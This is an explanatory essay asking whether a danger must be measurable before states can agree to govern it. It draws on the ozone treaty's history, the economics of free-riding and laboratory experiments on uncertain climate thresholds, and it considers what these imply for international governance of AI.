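# Does a threat have to be measurable before states can agree to govern it?

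## What does it mean to measure a threat?

International agreements on shared dangers usually rest on some kind of measurement. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty under which states phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. CFCs destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 km up. This ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet sunlight that causes skin cancer. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Many people who want a comparable agreement on artificial intelligence argue that the treaty worked because scientists could measure the threat, and that an agreement on AI will therefore have to wait until someone can measure its dangers too.

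In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) make the general claim that "measurability is often a precondition for cooperation". They ask what would let several states run a programme of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles about 20 km up, without having to trust one another. They draw on precedents including arms control, ozone, nuclear inspections and the radio spectrum. Three of the four authors work for Stardust Labs, a company that develops this technology, and the fourth, a law professor at Columbia University, consults for it. The measurements they recommend depend partly on engineered particles that carry a chemical tag, so their argument for measurement is also an argument for the kind of particle the company is working on. They do call deployment premature, and they present their precedents as illustrations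 rather than a full survey.

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, applies the same thought to AI. Dong contrasts climate change, which "offers measurable indicators", with AI, which is "a blank canvas" because experts cannot agree whether to worry most about unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines, and governments and companies promote whichever definition suits them. Dong recommends many competing forms of governance instead of one global agreement, and does not conclude that cooperation has to wait.

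Factors other than measurement may also explain the ozone treaty's success. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, credits scientific consensus, the existence of alternative technologies, and payments and technology transfers that made joining attractive to developing countries. Of these, only the consensus has much to do with measurement, and even then it matters a lot what people had measured.

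### From activity to harm

"The threat" in the ozone case is really a chain of four quantities, each of which drives the next.

| Link | For CFCs | How people measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Tonnes produced | Factory and customs records |
| Accumulated pressure | Chlorine in the stratosphere | Air samples, plus calculation |
| State of the system | Thickness of the ozone layer | Ground instruments, balloons, satellites |
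| Harm | Skin cancer | Medical records, plus statistical models |

A government can have exact figures for how much of a chemical is produced and only a rough idea of how much reaches the air. Production is easy to count because factories keep records, but it is harder to establish how much gas escapes. The treaty's limits exclude ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers use as feedstock (an ingredient for making something else). Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock would leak. As their title indicates, industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

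The gas that does escape accumulates in the atmosphere. If B is the amount in the atmosphere, E the amount emitted each year and τ the average lifetime of a molecule in years, then B grows by roughly E − B/τ each year. For CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, τ is about 50 years, so if all emissions stopped today, a little over a third of the present stock would remain after 50 years. Pressure therefore takes decades to fall after the activity stops. By contrast, the particles that Yahav and colleagues discuss stay up for about a year, so maintaining a layer of 17 million tonnes would take 17 million tonnes of new material annually. Scientists know the pressure link well. They sample long-lived gases near the ground and calculate how much chlorine will reach the stratosphere some years later, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) records a continuing fall in the controlled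 gases.

Ozone itself is also easy to measure, but changes from one year to the next are hard to interpret. *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026) gives the usual definition of the Antarctic ozone "hole" as the area where ozone drops below 220 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of ozone 2.2 mm thick at sea-level pressure and 0 °C. The 2025 hole was among the weakest in over two decades. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (World Meteorological Organization, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on September 18 (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). Chlorine had not surged in between. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (2026) attributes the greater loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

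So an accurate measurement of ozone can be a poor guide to the effect of CFCs. The main influences on ozone also change with altitude in the stratosphere. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) explains that they are chlorine and temperature at about 42 km, and the movement of air at about 22 km. To separate the effect of chlorine from that of weather, scientists have to calculate what ozone would have been like with different chlorine levels. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, did this for the 2025 hole and found that it would have been over a million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 25 years earlier, as quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025).

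Skin cancer is the consequence of CFCs that people care about most and can measure least well. Doctors can diagnose and count cases, although many cancer registries omit the most common types. But a tumour may appear decades after the exposure that caused it, and its likelihood also depends on skin type, holidays, clothing and how long people live, so nobody can attribute a particular patient's cancer to CFCs. Estimates of how many cancers CFCs cause, or the treaty prevents, come from models that combine ozone loss, ultraviolet exposure and human behaviour.

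Yahav and colleagues describe the same pattern for their own technology, in a chain that runs from the particles to the cooling effect, to changes in climate, and to damage on the ground. Each quantity in the chain is more relevant to policy than the one before and depends more on models.

### What a treaty limits, and how anyone checks it

A *threat variable*, such as the thickness of the ozone layer, shows how far a danger has advanced. A *control variable* is the quantity that a treaty limits. The Montreal Protocol's control variables are the production and consumption of CFCs and similar substances, and no state has promised a particular thickness of ozone. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* quotes the UN Environment Programme's description of the states' promises as "binding, time-targeted, and measurable commitments".

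Yahav and colleagues think this choice explains much of the treaty's success, because states could check production figures, whereas ozone thickness was a "contested downstream" metric. This makes their paper awkward support for the popular lesson about AI. Their ozone example shows the value of a measurable *control* variable, but people who want to wait until the dangers of AI are measurable are asking for a *threat* variable, which is probably much harder to obtain.

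In one of the paper's scenarios, a state blames another's aerosol injections for a severe drought. Under the proposed scheme, auditors would ask only whether the accused state had exceeded its agreed share of cooling. If it had not, the complaint would fail, regardless of the drought. This makes the dispute answerable, which is valuable, but it also means that every party could keep its obligations while somebody suffers the harm the agreement was supposed to prevent. How much this matters depends on how closely the control variable tracks the danger. For AI, the leading candidate for that variable is computing power. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power but concedes that "Compute is not harm".

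Some threats may not be directly observable. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) treats catastrophic risk from AI as an "unobservable variable" that developers infer from indicators such as a model's performance on tests of dangerous abilities. Even a reasonable inference can leave two governments plenty of room to disagree.

Monitoring and verification are also easy to confuse. *Monitoring* is repeated measurement of a threat or an activity, by anyone and for any purpose. *Verification* is checking whether a party to an agreement is meeting its obligations. A university that tracks chlorine in the air is monitoring, even if no treaty exists. Officials who compare a country's reported CFC production with its trade statistics are verifying.

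One set of data can serve both purposes. By the expression above, a year's emissions equal the growth in the stock plus B/τ, the amount that broke down. Scientists can therefore estimate global emissions from air samples alone and compare the result with what governments reported. If the estimate is clearly higher, someone has emitted unreported gas. The global total does not show which country was responsible, however. That requires *attribution*, tracing a measured change to its cause and to the actor responsible. Yahav and colleagues want tags in their particles for this reason, because winds would blend material from several states into one cloud within weeks.

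### Knowing the extent, the causes and the consequences

Governments also need to know more than numbers. In *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov divided knowledge about an environmental problem into its extent, its causes and its consequences across borders. For ozone, the extent is how much of the layer has been lost. The cause is chlorine, which comes from CFCs. The cross-border consequence is that CFCs from a spray can in one country thin the ozone above another.

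Dimitrov gave the most weight to information about cross-border consequences, arguing that a government needs it to work out what it would gain from acting with others. A country that suffers only from its own pollution can deal with it through domestic law, however precise the figures are. If Dimitrov is right, talk of "measuring the threat" has the wrong emphasis, since it usually refers to the extent of the problem. A government could know that extent precisely and still see no reason to negotiate. It could also have a convincing account of how harm will cross its borders before anyone has detected any harm.

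### How strong is the claim?

Measurement could matter for agreement in at least three ways. It may be necessary, so that states cannot agree without it. It may only help, by making agreement likelier or better. Or it may be sufficient, so that states will agree once they have it. A treaty that states concluded without measurement would count against necessity, and a well-measured danger that no treaty covers would count against sufficiency. The claim that measurement helps is harder to refute with single cases, and testing it takes experiments or comparisons between otherwise similar situations.

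Yahav and colleagues are inconsistent about how strongly cooperation depends on measurement. They write that shared metrics have "often" facilitated cooperation, but also call them "essential enablers", and in discussing the nuclear test ban they describe technical enablers as "necessary but not sufficient". They clearly reject the idea that measurement is enough. But "often a precondition" is an odd phrase, because a precondition, strictly speaking, must always hold. The most charitable reading is that for most serious problems between rival states, cooperation fails where measurement is missing. Establishing that would require examining how negotiations went on problems where measurement was missing, and a set of precedents made up mainly of existing regimes is poorly suited to this.

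The word "agreement" also needs defining, because it can refer to whether states *sign* a treaty, how *strict* the treaty is, or whether the parties *comply* with it. These outcomes don't always occur together, since a treaty that demands nothing is easy to sign and obey. Different measurements also plausibly affect different outcomes. Evidence that the danger is growing could persuade governments to accept tighter limits, while a reliable count of the control variable matters most for compliance. Yahav and colleagues make two claims when they write that independent observation makes agreements "more possible and more durable", and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

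### Why states want to see what others do

The main reason to expect any connection between measurement and agreement is *free-riding*, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. Suppose that ten states share an atmosphere, and that cutting emissions costs a state 3 units and brings 1 unit of benefit to each of the ten. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and comes out 7 ahead, so every state prefers universal cuts to none. But a state does even better if only the other nine cut, because it then receives 9 at no cost. A state that cuts alone loses 2.

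A promise to cut is worth more if others can see whether the state keeps it. A government that expects to catch cheats can make its own cuts conditional on everyone else's, while one that cannot check has to wonder whether it is the only one cutting. Yahav and colleagues imagine a member of an aerosol programme that secretly injects less than its share, saves the money and relies on its partners to keep the planet cool. Continuous measurement would reveal the shortfall, and the tags would show whose particles were missing.

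Measurement helps much less with states that free-ride by never signing. Staying out of a treaty is public, so no instrument is needed to detect it. Dealing with outsiders takes some reward for joining or penalty for refusing. The Montreal Protocol used both. It provided money for developing countries and restricted trade with non-members. Even inside a treaty, detection deters only if the state that gets caught faces consequences.

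*Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a report on AI governance from the London think tank Chatham House, observes that geopolitical rivals "cannot trust mutual constraints on military capabilities". A state that holds back while its rival secretly presses on may lose more than what it gave up by holding back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an analysis of AI governance as a failure of coordination, argues that solving the technical problem of AI safety would not end the race, because safe AI would still give an advantage to whoever had it first. On that view, measuring the danger better would leave much of the incentive to defect in place. Being able to observe what rivals are doing would address that incentive more directly.

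### Diffuse risk

Measuring a threat is easiest to picture when there is something definite to count. A *diffuse risk* is a danger that builds up from the small effects of many systems and users, with no single event or actor behind it. *Expert Assessment* (2025) studies such dangers in the form of AI's systemic environmental risks. These are harms to climate, wildlife and fresh water that come more from AI's spread through the rest of the economy than from the electricity and water it consumes.

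Suppose that AI tools make prospecting, logging and freight a few per cent cheaper, and that thousands of firms adopt them. Each firm expands slightly, and forests shrink faster. Satellites can measure forest loss very well, so it is a good threat variable. But in Dimitrov's terms, we would know the extent of the problem and not its cause, because crop prices, new roads and droughts also affect forests. Nobody could say with confidence how much of the change AI brought about, let alone which model or company was responsible.

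CFC emissions also came from many small sources, since hundreds of millions of people owned refrigerators and spray cans. The problem was manageable because those emissions consisted of the same few chemicals, made by a fairly small number of companies. A treaty could limit production at the factories without regulating the people who used the products. The forest example has no equivalent of the CFC molecule to count, and limiting the AI developers' computing power would restrict useful and harmful applications alike.

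## Do people cooperate more when they know where the danger begins?

Economists call the earlier free-riding example, where a cut cost a state 3 units and gave each of ten states 1 unit of benefit, a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but they are all worse off if everyone holds back.

Now suppose that every state also loses 20 units unless all ten make the cut. If the other nine cut, a state that joins them ends up 7 units ahead. A state that holds back gets 9 units of benefit but loses 20, which leaves it 11 behind, so it has a selfish reason to cut. If nobody else cuts, however, a state that cuts alone makes itself 2 units worse off and doesn't prevent the loss. This is a *coordination game*, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. It has two stable outcomes, and the players' main task is to settle on the better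 one. Each outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, the worse outcome in which no state cuts.

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) used this difference to ask whether fear of a climate tipping point could hold a treaty together. In Barrett's model, each country suffers a large, abrupt extra loss if total cuts fall short of a threshold. If countries know where the threshold is, and the loss is large enough compared with the cost of avoiding it, a treaty only has to set each country's share of the cuts, because the prospect of the loss deters countries from doing less.

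Barrett uses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues to show how this would work. Six players received €40 each and had to put a total of €120 into a common fund over ten rounds. If they fell short, each faced a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Half of the ten groups failed, and Barrett thinks the main reason is that the players could not talk to each other. Under a treaty, each would pay €20 and keep €20. If one player left the treaty, the other five could reduce their total to €84, because the deserter would then do no worse by paying the missing €36 than by risking the loss. The deserter would end up with €4 instead of the €20 each player keeps under the treaty.

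Even in theory, countries that know the threshold may still fail to cooperate. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries know exactly how far they must cut emissions to avoid a catastrophe, which is 600 units between them. Avoiding it is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, but a country acting only in its own interest will do its share only if it would lose at least about 421. The two figures differ because the cuts also reduce ordinary, gradual warming, and most of that benefit goes to other countries. If the loss falls between 50 and 421, the countries still face a prisoner's dilemma.

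Uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation much harder. If countries know that disaster strikes when their combined cuts fall below 600 units, the 600th unit is worth a great deal to all of them. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, leaving out one unit only makes disaster slightly more likely, and the money a country saves may be worth more to it than avoiding the added risk. Every other country can reason the same way. Barrett concludes that this uncertainty can give countries reason to cut more as a group and yet lead them to cut less. He jokingly suggests a Doomsday Machine that would set off a catastrophe at a fixed concentration of greenhouse gases, so that everyone would know where the threshold was.

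### How much uncertainty is too much?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They put the students in groups of ten and gave each student money to buy poker chips for a joint project. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, although the instructions did not mention climate. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1.00 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

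When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, the obvious solution was for each player to buy 15, ten cheap and five expensive. This cost each player €6, and each finished with €12.50 after starting with €11. If nobody bought any, each player finished €4 below zero, and the shortfall came out of a separate €20 set aside for each of them. A group could not avoid the loss with cheap chips alone, because there were only 100 of them and the threshold was never below 100.

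Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *W* chips wide. Inside that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*W*, so it saves its buyer an average of 15/*W* euros. The buyer also gets the usual €0.05. A dear chip is therefore worth buying, for a selfish player who is indifferent to risk, only if

0.05 + 15/*W* > 1.00

which means that *W* must be below about 15.8. With a range of 10 chips, the buyer gets back €1.55 on average for each euro. With a range of 20, the return is only €0.80. The chip is still an excellent purchase for the group, since ten players gain €0.80 each, but the buyer loses by it. So the model puts a sharp dividing line between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, which would look much alike to most people.

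Each row below covers ten groups.

| Possible threshold | Average return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Mean chips per group | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches it | 151 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 113 | 0 | 46% |
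| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77 | 0 | 18% |

Contributions fell where the model predicted they would. Widening the range in which the threshold could lie from 10 to 20 chips cut the average group contribution by 36 chips, and widening it again to 30 made little further difference. With a 20-chip range, the most generous group contributed 139 chips, one short of the lowest total that might have averted the danger.

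The 40% success rate for the narrowest range understates how well those groups did, because it counts only the four that bought enough chips to be certain of safety. The other six still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) later put the average chance across all ten groups at 75%, not far below the success rate of groups that knew the threshold.

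People were also less selfish than the model assumes. It predicts that groups will buy no chips once the range is wider than 15.8, but every group facing a wider range bought at least 55. Their chance of success collapsed anyway, because a group that buys 117 chips when it needs at least 140 still suffers the catastrophe and gets only the small everyday benefit for its money.

Communication did not make up for the uncertainty. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, and everyone saw the results. As the range widened, the average proposal rose from 152 to 166 chips, while the average purchase halved. Players who knew the threshold used their proposals and pledges to settle on a plan, while many who did not know it used them to encourage the others to buy more.

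It is unclear how general the sharp break is. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that in earlier experiments only a very large increase in uncertainty reduced contributions, while moderate increases had no significant effect. Those experiments are not closely comparable, because they mostly used groups of five who could not communicate, and each participant played with several ranges.

### Does it matter how bad the catastrophe would be?

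People can also be uncertain about the size of the harm. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had already used the same game, with 400 students, to separate this uncertainty from uncertainty about the threshold. The loss was €15 in some groups and could be anything from €10 to €20 in others. The threshold was exactly 150 chips for some groups and somewhere between 100 and 200 for others.

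Groups did no worse when they didn't know the size of the loss. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the loss avoided catastrophe, compared with eight of the ten that knew both. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance of avoiding it. Results were similar when the loss was uncertain too.

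The harm is often the hardest thing to measure, as skin cancer was in the case of CFCs. Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that negotiators can manage without a precise estimate of it. But the uncertainty in their game was mild. A player who bought nothing could save at most €6, and the smallest possible loss was €10, so a player who knew the threshold and trusted the others had good reason to pay, however large the loss was. The experiment does not show what happens when some people think the loss may be trivial or doubt that any danger exists. Dong's complaint that experts cannot agree on what to worry about suggests that disagreements about AI are often of this more basic kind.

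An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. In Barrett and Dannenberg's (2014) *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, groups that faced no catastrophe bought an average of 49 chips. The average was 77 with a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 with a known threshold. So people contributed more when they faced a catastrophe at an uncertain threshold, though not enough to prevent it. However, the three papers are not independent tests, because the 2014 study of different ranges took its groups with the known threshold and the widest range from the 2012 experiment, and the figures in the comparison with no threshold match those groups too.

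### Warnings in the middle of the game

In all of these games, players bought chips once and never learned anything new about the threshold. But governments negotiate for decades and hope that science will improve in the meantime. Researchers have looked for early-warning signals that a tipping point is near, such as "critical slowing down", in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances.

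Hurlstone and colleagues tested in 2025 whether a warning could rescue cooperation that had started under great uncertainty. They divided 240 people at the University of Western Australia into groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If a group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, a surprise announcement narrowed the range for some of the uncertain groups to either $84–$156 or $108–$132.

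Groups that knew the threshold contributed $119 on average, and those that never received a warning contributed $101. The vague warning raised the average to $109, which was not a significant improvement, and the precise one raised it to $124. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% reached $120, the middle of every range, compared with 30% of those with no warning, 40% with the vague warning and 70% with the precise one.

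The evidence for the precise warning is weaker than those percentages make it seem. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant. The rise in contributions after the warning was statistically significant, but the groups that received it had already been contributing slightly more than the other uncertain groups, so the totals somewhat overstate its effect.

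Groups also showed little caution. Those with the precise warning could guarantee their safety by contributing $132, or $22 per person, but only 20% did. Most aimed for about $120, $2 less per person, and accepted roughly even odds of losing almost everything. Even when a threshold is measured well, people seem to aim for its most likely position rather than the safe end of the range.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a later, larger experiment by the same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, in which 750 people in the United Kingdom played online in groups of five, with 40 tokens each. Some groups started with a threshold of around 100 tokens and got the bad news halfway through that it was closer to 150. The two levels stand loosely for the international goals of limiting warming to 2 °C and 1.5 °C. Other groups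 faced one of the two levels from the start, with or without uncertainty. The median contributions shown here are from Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), *Supplementary Materials*, and appear with the share of groups that reached the middle of their final range.

| What players knew about the threshold | Median contribution (tokens) | Groups reaching the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 108 | 100% |
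| 50–150 | 114 | 80% |
| Exactly 150 | 152 | 64% |
| 100–200 | 142 | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 140 | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 148 | 36% |

At the lower level, uncertainty did not reduce contributions. The median was slightly, but not significantly, higher with a range of 50–150 than with a threshold of exactly 100. This conflicts with the earlier experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the range was narrower than the $0–$240 they had used before. They calculate that, with the uncertain threshold, a group trying to maximise its joint earnings would contribute about 119 tokens, more than the 100 it needs when it knows the threshold, while a group of selfish players would contribute about 66. The actual groups' contributions were much closer to 119.

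Groups that didn't know the exact threshold still ran a greater risk. A group that contributes 114 tokens when the threshold may be anywhere from 50 to 150 has about a 64% chance of avoiding the loss, whereas every group that knew the threshold was 100 reached it. So uncertainty can make a loss more likely even when it doesn't change how much people contribute.

At the higher threshold of 150 tokens, uncertainty did reduce contributions, but 36% of the groups that knew the exact figure still fell short. Reaching the threshold took three quarters of the players' tokens. Barrett had argued that a known threshold works only when the loss is large compared with the cost of avoiding it, and here the cost was high.

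The warning made groups contribute more, but they were no more likely to reach 150 tokens than groups that had faced the uncertain higher threshold from the beginning. The warning came late, and five players could together add at most 100 tokens in the second half, so a group with fewer than 50 tokens at the halfway point could not reach 150.

When the range was wide, Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had almost no chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the groups without a warning in the 2025 experiment had an average chance of 42%, although their range was wider. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that uncertainty seems to do less damage when people play repeatedly. Their players saw what each of the others had contributed after every round, while Barrett and Dannenberg's players found out only when the game was over. In the terms of the previous section, the repeated games had perfect monitoring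 of the control variable, and that may partly compensate for poor knowledge of the threat. This is only a suggestion, because none of the experiments was designed to test it and the games also differed in group size, stakes and rules. A direct test would vary whether players can see each other's contributions while keeping the uncertainty about the threshold the same.

Real warnings may be less precise than the information that worked in the 2025 laboratory experiment, which put the threshold within about 10% either side of its expected value. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) discusses the limitations of the usual statistical signals and alternative explanations for them. Barrett notes that such signals can miss some thresholds and falsely indicate others. They also appear only as a threshold gets close, when avoiding it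 has become expensive or impossible.

For this reason Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that negotiators stop relying on natural thresholds to deter free-riders. A treaty can itself create a coordination game, in which each country wants to join as long as it expects the others to. They say the Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with non-members, which works if losing the trade costs a country more than it saves by free-riding. They also mention the treaty on oil pollution from tankers, which relied on a technical standard that became more attractive to each country as others adopted it. Neither method requires anyone to know where the danger begins. If they are right, a well-measured threshold is only one way to give countries a reason to cooperate.

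### Is it better not to know who will lose?

Ignorance may help negotiations, because people find it easier to agree on a fair rule before they know how it will affect them. The political scientist Oran Young applied this idea, called the *veil of uncertainty*, to international agreements, and the economists Na and Shin developed a formal model of it in 1998.

Suppose that a disaster will cost one of ten states 50 units, and that a treaty costing each state 2 units would prevent it, provided all ten join. While nobody knows which state is in danger, each faces an expected loss of 5 and gains 3 on average by joining. Then scientists identify the threatened state. The other nine now have nothing to gain, and the treaty fails, even though the danger is just as large and everyone understands it better. The threatened state could rescue the treaty by paying the others' 18 units as well as its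 own 2, which is still much less than the 50 it would lose. Uncertainty about which state is in danger therefore matters most when such payments are difficult, for instance because the threatened state is poor or the others do not trust it to pay.

Barrett's own model contains a mild version of the same idea. A treaty might leave one country outside to free-ride on the rest, but during negotiations no country knows whether it would be that one, so they all prefer a treaty that includes everyone.

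The threshold experiments do not contradict this, because they tested a different kind of ignorance. Their players did not know how much the group had to do, but they knew that failure would hurt them all alike, so there were no expected winners for a veil to hide. In the example of the ten states, everybody knows how much to do but nobody knows who would suffer. Knowing a shared threshold should therefore help people agree, even though knowing who stands to lose may make agreement harder.

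The same research often identifies both the threshold and who would be harmed by crossing it. A better model of an ice sheet may show how much warming would make it collapse, which coasts would flood and which countries would escape. The information about cross-border consequences that Dimitrov valued most may therefore show some governments that they would gain nothing from acting together. What governments learn matters as much as how precise it is, because evidence that every country is vulnerable strengthens the case for a treaty, while evidence that only a few are could prevent one.

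The example above covers only the decision to join. States that sign without knowing whether they are in danger may later learn that they never were. If the treaty depended on that uncertainty, they then need some other reason to stay.

### From students to states

Historians cannot rerun the ozone negotiations with worse data, but experimenters can change how uncertain a threshold is and keep everything else the same. Barrett and Dannenberg gave one group a range of 10 chips and another a range of 20, and cooperation broke down in the group with the wider range. This is good evidence that the precision of a threshold can affect whether people cooperate, and for the reason Barrett proposed.

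The limit of 15.8 chips follows from the prices in the game, so it isn't evidence for how precisely a real threshold must be known. For players to face a coordination game, the range has to be narrower than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip to its buyer. If missing the threshold had cost each player €150 instead of €15, the limit would have been about 158 chips, and even the widest range in the experiment would have left them with a coordination game. A large enough loss can therefore make cooperation worthwhile out of self-interest even when the threshold is poorly known. Barrett points out that if the possible loss had no limit, each country would want to do everything it could whatever the others did. The size of the harm therefore matters, although varying it between €10 and €20 made no difference.

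Hurlstone and colleagues are also cautious about their own numbers, saying it is extremely difficult to match the stakes and ranges in such a game to those that countries face. Their 2026 participants had an average age of 40 and came from a broader population than the usual students, which is somewhat reassuring, but they were still private individuals playing for a bonus in sessions of about 25 minutes.

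States also differ from these players in ways that matter more than age. Every player in a group had the same money, costs and potential loss, whereas a treaty has to bring together rich and poor countries, some much more exposed than others. Players decided for themselves, without ministries, industries or voters to satisfy. They could not refuse to take part or punish a player who broke a pledge, so the experiments leave out both states that free-ride by never signing and the penalties a treaty can impose.

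The players also had unusually good information about the uncertainty they faced. They knew that a threshold existed, what the exact limits of its range were, and that every number in the range was equally likely. Governments may disagree about all three. A government that would find cuts expensive has an incentive to favour the scientists who put the threshold far away, which players in the games could not do.

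Many dangers also have no threshold. Harm from a diffuse risk may grow with each additional system or user without ever becoming abrupt. The closest laboratory comparison for such risks is Barrett and Dannenberg's groups that faced no catastrophe, which bought 49 chips when 100 would have been best for them. Those players already knew the exact costs and benefits of every chip. Better measurement could not have helped them, because they lacked a reason to pay for benefits that went mostly to other people.

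## Had ozone loss been measured when states agreed to cut CFCs?

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs, scientists had measured a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica but had not proved its cause. The latest international assessment had found no significant global trend, so the diplomats did not know whether the world as a whole had lost any ozone.

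The table's earlier entries draw on *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, a proposed rule in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the state of the science. The proposal appeared in the *Federal Register* (1987) three months after the signing. The dates of the two treaties match those in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol Final Act* (1987), the conference's official record.

| Date | Decision or finding | What scientists knew about ozone loss |
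|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone | A hypothesis, with no observed loss |
| From 1978 | The United States, Sweden and others ban most CFC aerosols | Forecasts only |
| 22 March 1985 | Vienna Convention: states promise to cooperate on research, without limiting CFCs | No significant global change |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole | Spring ozone there about 40% below its late-1970s level, cause unknown |
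| 1986 | International scientific assessment | No significant trend in total ozone, but a decline at about 40 km |
| 16 September 1987 | 24 states and the European Economic Community sign the Montreal Protocol, with a 50% cut from 1998 | Cause of the hole unproven, signs of global loss under review |
| 30 September 1987 | First results from research flights into the hole | Strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs is responsible |
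| March 1988 | Report of the Ozone Trends Panel | Loss confirmed over the northern mid-latitudes |
| June 1990 | London meeting: phase-out by 2000 | Loss and its main cause established |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen meeting: phase-out by 1996 | Mid-latitude losses now found in spring and summer too |

States adopted the Vienna Convention two months before the British team published its report on the ozone hole, so the hole cannot explain the agreement. It cannot explain the aerosol bans either, because they came earlier still. Aerosols accounted for over half of American CFC consumption in the early 1970s. The US ban, which was based on a four-year-old theory, cut CFC use in aerosols by about 95%.

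### A loss too small to see

The 1986 assessment cited an estimate that total ozone had fallen by 0.003% per decade between 1970 and 1983, with a margin of error of 1.2% either way. Ozone at about 40 km had declined by 0.2% to 0.3% a year during the 1970s, but increases in the lower atmosphere had cancelled this out.

These results were consistent with the theory, since the models of the time implied that CFCs had by then removed less than 1% of the world's ozone. In the EPA's middle forecast, which assumed no further regulation, the loss would reach 0.9% in 2000, 3% in 2020 and 40% in 2075. Ozone would not fall by 1.2% in a decade until the 2010s. A government that wanted to see a clear global decline before acting might therefore have had to wait decades, and CFCs already in the air would have gone on destroying ozone long after that.

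Two observations suggested a larger loss, but the EPA declined to use either. One was the Antarctic hole, and the other was a preliminary analysis of ground and satellite data suggesting that global ozone had fallen by 3% to 5% in six years. Both losses were much greater than the models could account for, and the satellite data needed checking because instruments drift. The EPA wrote that it had "de facto assumed" that the hole was unrelated to CFCs. The official case for the treaty therefore rested on models that had not predicted the hole, the only dramatic ozone loss observed by then.

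Scientists did have good measurements of the CFCs building up in the atmosphere. Concentrations of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had risen by about 5% a year since 1978, and those of CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics, by about 10%. Worldwide production had also started growing again after a lull in the early 1980s. Anyone who accepted the basic chemistry had reason to expect ozone loss if this continued.

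### Acting on a forecast

Dimitrov used the ozone treaty as evidence that governments can cooperate without firm knowledge of a problem's extent or causes. He argued that the extent and causes of ozone loss were still uncertain when governments signed, but nobody disputed that more ultraviolet light would harm people in every country. Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes* also treats ozone as a case of cooperation under uncertainty, alongside climate change and forests.

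The primary documents support most of this, although Dimitrov gives too little weight to the 1985 report. By September 1987 scientists had measured the extent of the loss over Antarctica and had a strong lead on its cause. An expedition in 1986 had found 20 to 50 times as much chlorine monoxide, a by-product of ozone destruction, there as elsewhere. Scientists were still uncertain about the exact mechanism, the role of weather, and whether the same thing could happen over populated areas.

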